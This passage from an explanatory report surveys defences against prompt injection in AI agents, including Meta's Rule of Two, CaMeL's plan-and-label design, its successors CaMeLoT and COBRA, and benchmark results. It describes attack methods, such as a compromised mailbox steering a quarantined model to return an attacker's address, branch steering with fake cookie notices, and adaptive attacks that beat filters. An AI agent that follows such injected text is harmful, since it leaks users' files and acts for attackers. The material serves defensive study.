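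#### Applying the rule at Brackwater

All three of Brackwater's agents have all three properties, so the rule doesn't help decide which agent to repair first, but it does help compare repairs. Making the operations agent read-only removes property C. Preventing the office assistant from reading outsiders' mail, or anything copied from it, removes property A. Requiring approval for the support agent's replies removes property C only to the extent that the approval works.

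The rule depends on an accurate audit. Without one, an engineer might think that an agent reading only the issue list lacked A, or that the office assistant lacked C. In Meta's example of a coding agent with access to production systems, software filters the agent's sources by "author-lineage". This filtering requires the labels of origin that Brackwater doesn't yet have.

Meta says the rule is no guarantee. An agent with only two properties can still give its user false information, and a user can approve a warning without reading it. Anthropic's experiment suggests that the second problem is serious.

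### CaMeL

The Rule of Two restricts a whole session. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, follows individual values instead, so an agent can read a stranger's email and use private data in the same task. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no outside data, and writes a plan in a restricted form of the Python programming language.
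2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and calls the tools.
3. When the plan needs something from an untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value of a fixed type, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy that looks at the tool, the values and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

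Suppose a Brackwater employee writes, "Send last year's contract to the address in Dana's email." The plan might be:

```
message  = read_email(from="Dana")
address  = quarantined_model("Find the address", message, EmailAddress)
contract = read_file("last-year-contract")
send_email(to=address, attachment=contract)
```

An attacker has got into Dana's mailbox, and the email also asks the agent to send out the personnel files. Only the quarantined model reads that request, and it can't add a line to the plan, but it can return the attacker's address instead of Dana's. If the fixed plan were the only defense, the agent would then send the contract to the attacker.

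The labels are there to prevent this. When the interpreter computes a value v from values v₁ to vₙ, a cautious rule for its sources is

sources(v) = sources(v₁) ∪ … ∪ sources(vₙ)

The new value has every source of the old ones. Its readers follow the rule already given for summaries at Brackwater, so only people who could read all the old values may read it. A policy for sending email could then require

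to ∈ readers(attachment)

Only Brackwater's staff and Dana's company are permitted to read the contract. The attacker's address is not among the permitted readers, so the interpreter blocks the email, however persuasive the hostile text was. If someone had labelled the contract as readable by anyone, the same policy would have allowed the email.

#### Results and costs

Narisetty and colleagues report results on AgentDojo, the set of simulated office tasks that Choi and colleagues also used. CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens, which makes each task more expensive.

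A loss of seven percentage points would be small. Choi and colleagues found a much larger loss, but they used CaMeL's strict mode, and their choice of model and tasks may also have contributed.

In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that AgentDojo makes CaMeL look more practical than it is. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. Their own 60 tasks, which cover shopping, software projects and daily life, all require this. On these tasks, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed none of the tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. Undefended GPT-4o completed 53%.

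The zero is weak evidence about an average workload, because Li and colleagues chose only the kind of task that a fixed plan handles worst. But many jobs in error trackers and ticket queues are like this. If a developer asks an agent to fix the open issues in Sentry, the steps depend on what is in the issues, so neither the developer nor the model can plan them before the issues have been read.

Vague requests are also more dangerous than precise ones in agents that don't use CaMeL. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted tasks by how much the user left open. When the user let the outside text determine the action, as in "do everything on my to-do list", attacks on an undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more precise kinds of request. Asking an agent to "add new tickets to the issue list" is therefore safer than asking it to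 "deal with" them, and takes no extra effort.

#### Criticisms

Most tests of CaMeL and similar designs use attacks written before the defence existed. Narisetty and colleagues warn that older defences, which try to recognise hostile text or train the model to ignore it, once looked strong because they were tested the same way. When other researchers adapted their attacks to twelve published defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

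The AutoDojo benchmark partly addresses this concern, because it rewrites each attack over six rounds based on what succeeds. A filter called PIGuard, which had stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, let 28% of the rewritten ones through. CaMeL remained the most effective of the ten defences overall. Rewording an attack doesn't change where a value came from, so it shouldn't help against CaMeL if the policies are right. CaMeL also reduced task completion more than any other defence on four of the five models.

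Narisetty and colleagues list further gaps, some of which CaMeL's developers found themselves. An attacker can sometimes cause an error that occurs only if a secret has a certain value, then learn something about the secret from whether the agent continued. CaMeL also doesn't try to stop hostile text from producing a misleading summary, so it wouldn't protect an analyst who reads only an agent's account of the firewall log.

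#### Successors in 2026

Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT to check the plan before any tool runs. A security team might require that an agent never disconnects a computer from the network without approval from the incident response team:

Always(isolated(host) ⇒ approved(host))

CaMeLoT turns the plan into a diagram of every path the program could take and searches for one that breaks the rule. If it finds one, it gives that path to the planning model, which tries to repair the plan. This catches the missing approval before the program runs rather than halfway through an emergency. Some checks still have to wait until the program is running because they depend on what the agent finds.

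*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) extended CaMeL to agents that click and type on a screen. The planner can't see the screen, so it writes a plan with branches for what might appear. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. However, the branches allow an attack that the researchers call branch steering. If the plan includes a step to dismiss any cookie notice, an attacker can make an advertisement look like one, and the agent clicks the advertisement. The attacker adds no instructions and only influences which of the planned steps the agent takes. An agent that reads alerts could have the same weakness if its plan included a step to disconnect a computer whenever an alert looked serious.

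*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a remedy called COBRA. Before the agent sees any outside data, the planner attaches limits to each branch, such as which sites it may contact and which values it may submit. Separate software then checks every web request and MCP call against those limits. In the team's own tests, no attack succeeded against COBRA, and it kept 97% of its ability to do normal tasks. Of the 74 attacks that all the systems could run, 87.8% succeeded against the earlier design by Foerster and colleagues.

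That comparison makes COBRA look a little better than it is, because the earlier design left out CaMeL's policies on data and COBRA's team wrote both the test and the defence. COBRA also blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks in four existing benchmarks, which is better evidence. It doesn't check whether what the agent sees is true, so a false alert could still lead the agent down a permitted branch. Without a description of what a site can do, COBRA can only restrict which sites the agent contacts, and the permitted sites might include one that forwards requests, as Bing did.

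### How far better models can go

Most of these repairs would matter less if models never mistook a stranger's text for an instruction, and models are getting closer to that. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to figures OpenAI published on October 7. Its failure rate on indirect attacks was 2.87%, compared with 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's earlier tests, which is a modest improvement if the tests were the same.

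Anthropic's results are better. It commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 attack scenarios ten times each on coding agents in July 2026. With the automatic check switched on, no attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Without it, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 5.83% of attempts with OpenAI's equivalent check and 19.03% without it.

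Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the models in the test. The 720 attempts on each model repeated only 72 scenarios. As with LogJack, if repeats always had the same outcome, a model with no failures could still have a true failure rate of up to about 5%.

Attackers can also improve their chances by trying repeatedly. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, in which attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, attackers making a hundred of them would have succeeded at least once about 99% of the time. The actual rate was lower, so the model's resistance to some attacks was more than luck.

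Training an agent on more injection attacks may not be enough to protect it from hijacking. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which such training left agents easier to hijack. A large collection may repeat the same attack many times, so its size is a poor measure of what a model can learn from it.

Better measurements would also help. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) draws on a study of 14 models to present a test method that adapts its attacks and isolates one variable at a time. This kind of method could help explain why Sonnet 4.6 resisted LogJack but not Ghostjacking.

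Even a model that never followed instructions from strangers could do harm by believing false information they supplied, as Choi and colleagues showed in tests with forged data. Files shared too widely would also remain a problem, because a better model is better at finding them.

### Who should make the repairs

Platforms that store the text tend to leave the main repair to others. Sentry declined to fix the root cause of Agentjacking, and Supabase tells customers to keep agents away from production data. Supabase does accept some responsibility. It wrote of customers who build alone, "It's up to us to help them deploy as securely as possible." In 2025 it planned to add a production mode that would lock down riskier functions, and access tokens limited to particular tools and data. It also asked companies that make AI development tools to treat a connection to Supabase as suitable only for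 development unless they have very strict controls.

Makers of agents differ in how much they ask of customers. OpenAI tells companies' security teams to verify whom an agent is acting for and to keep its tasks within permitted bounds, because a valid login doesn't show which actions anyone has authorised. Anthropic objects that permission requests leave the reviewing to users, and it has made its automatic check the default for most of its plans. The two positions lead to different products but are compatible, since OpenAI is addressing security departments and Anthropic mostly individual developers.

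No single party has enough information to make all the repairs. Sentry knows that a report came in through a public key, but not what the agent reading it can do. The agent's maker can include a label for such reports in the agent's context and have software enforce it, but only if Sentry supplies the label. Cloudflare can't tell whether a customer's log reader may also change DNS records. Only the customer can see which tools the agent has together, so the customer has to decide which ones to connect.

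Customers are also the least likely to understand the risk, so platforms and makers have good reason to choose safe defaults. If Supabase's server started in read-only mode instead of leaving customers to switch it on, a developer who wanted an agent to change data would have to ask for write access, and the data's owner could refuse.
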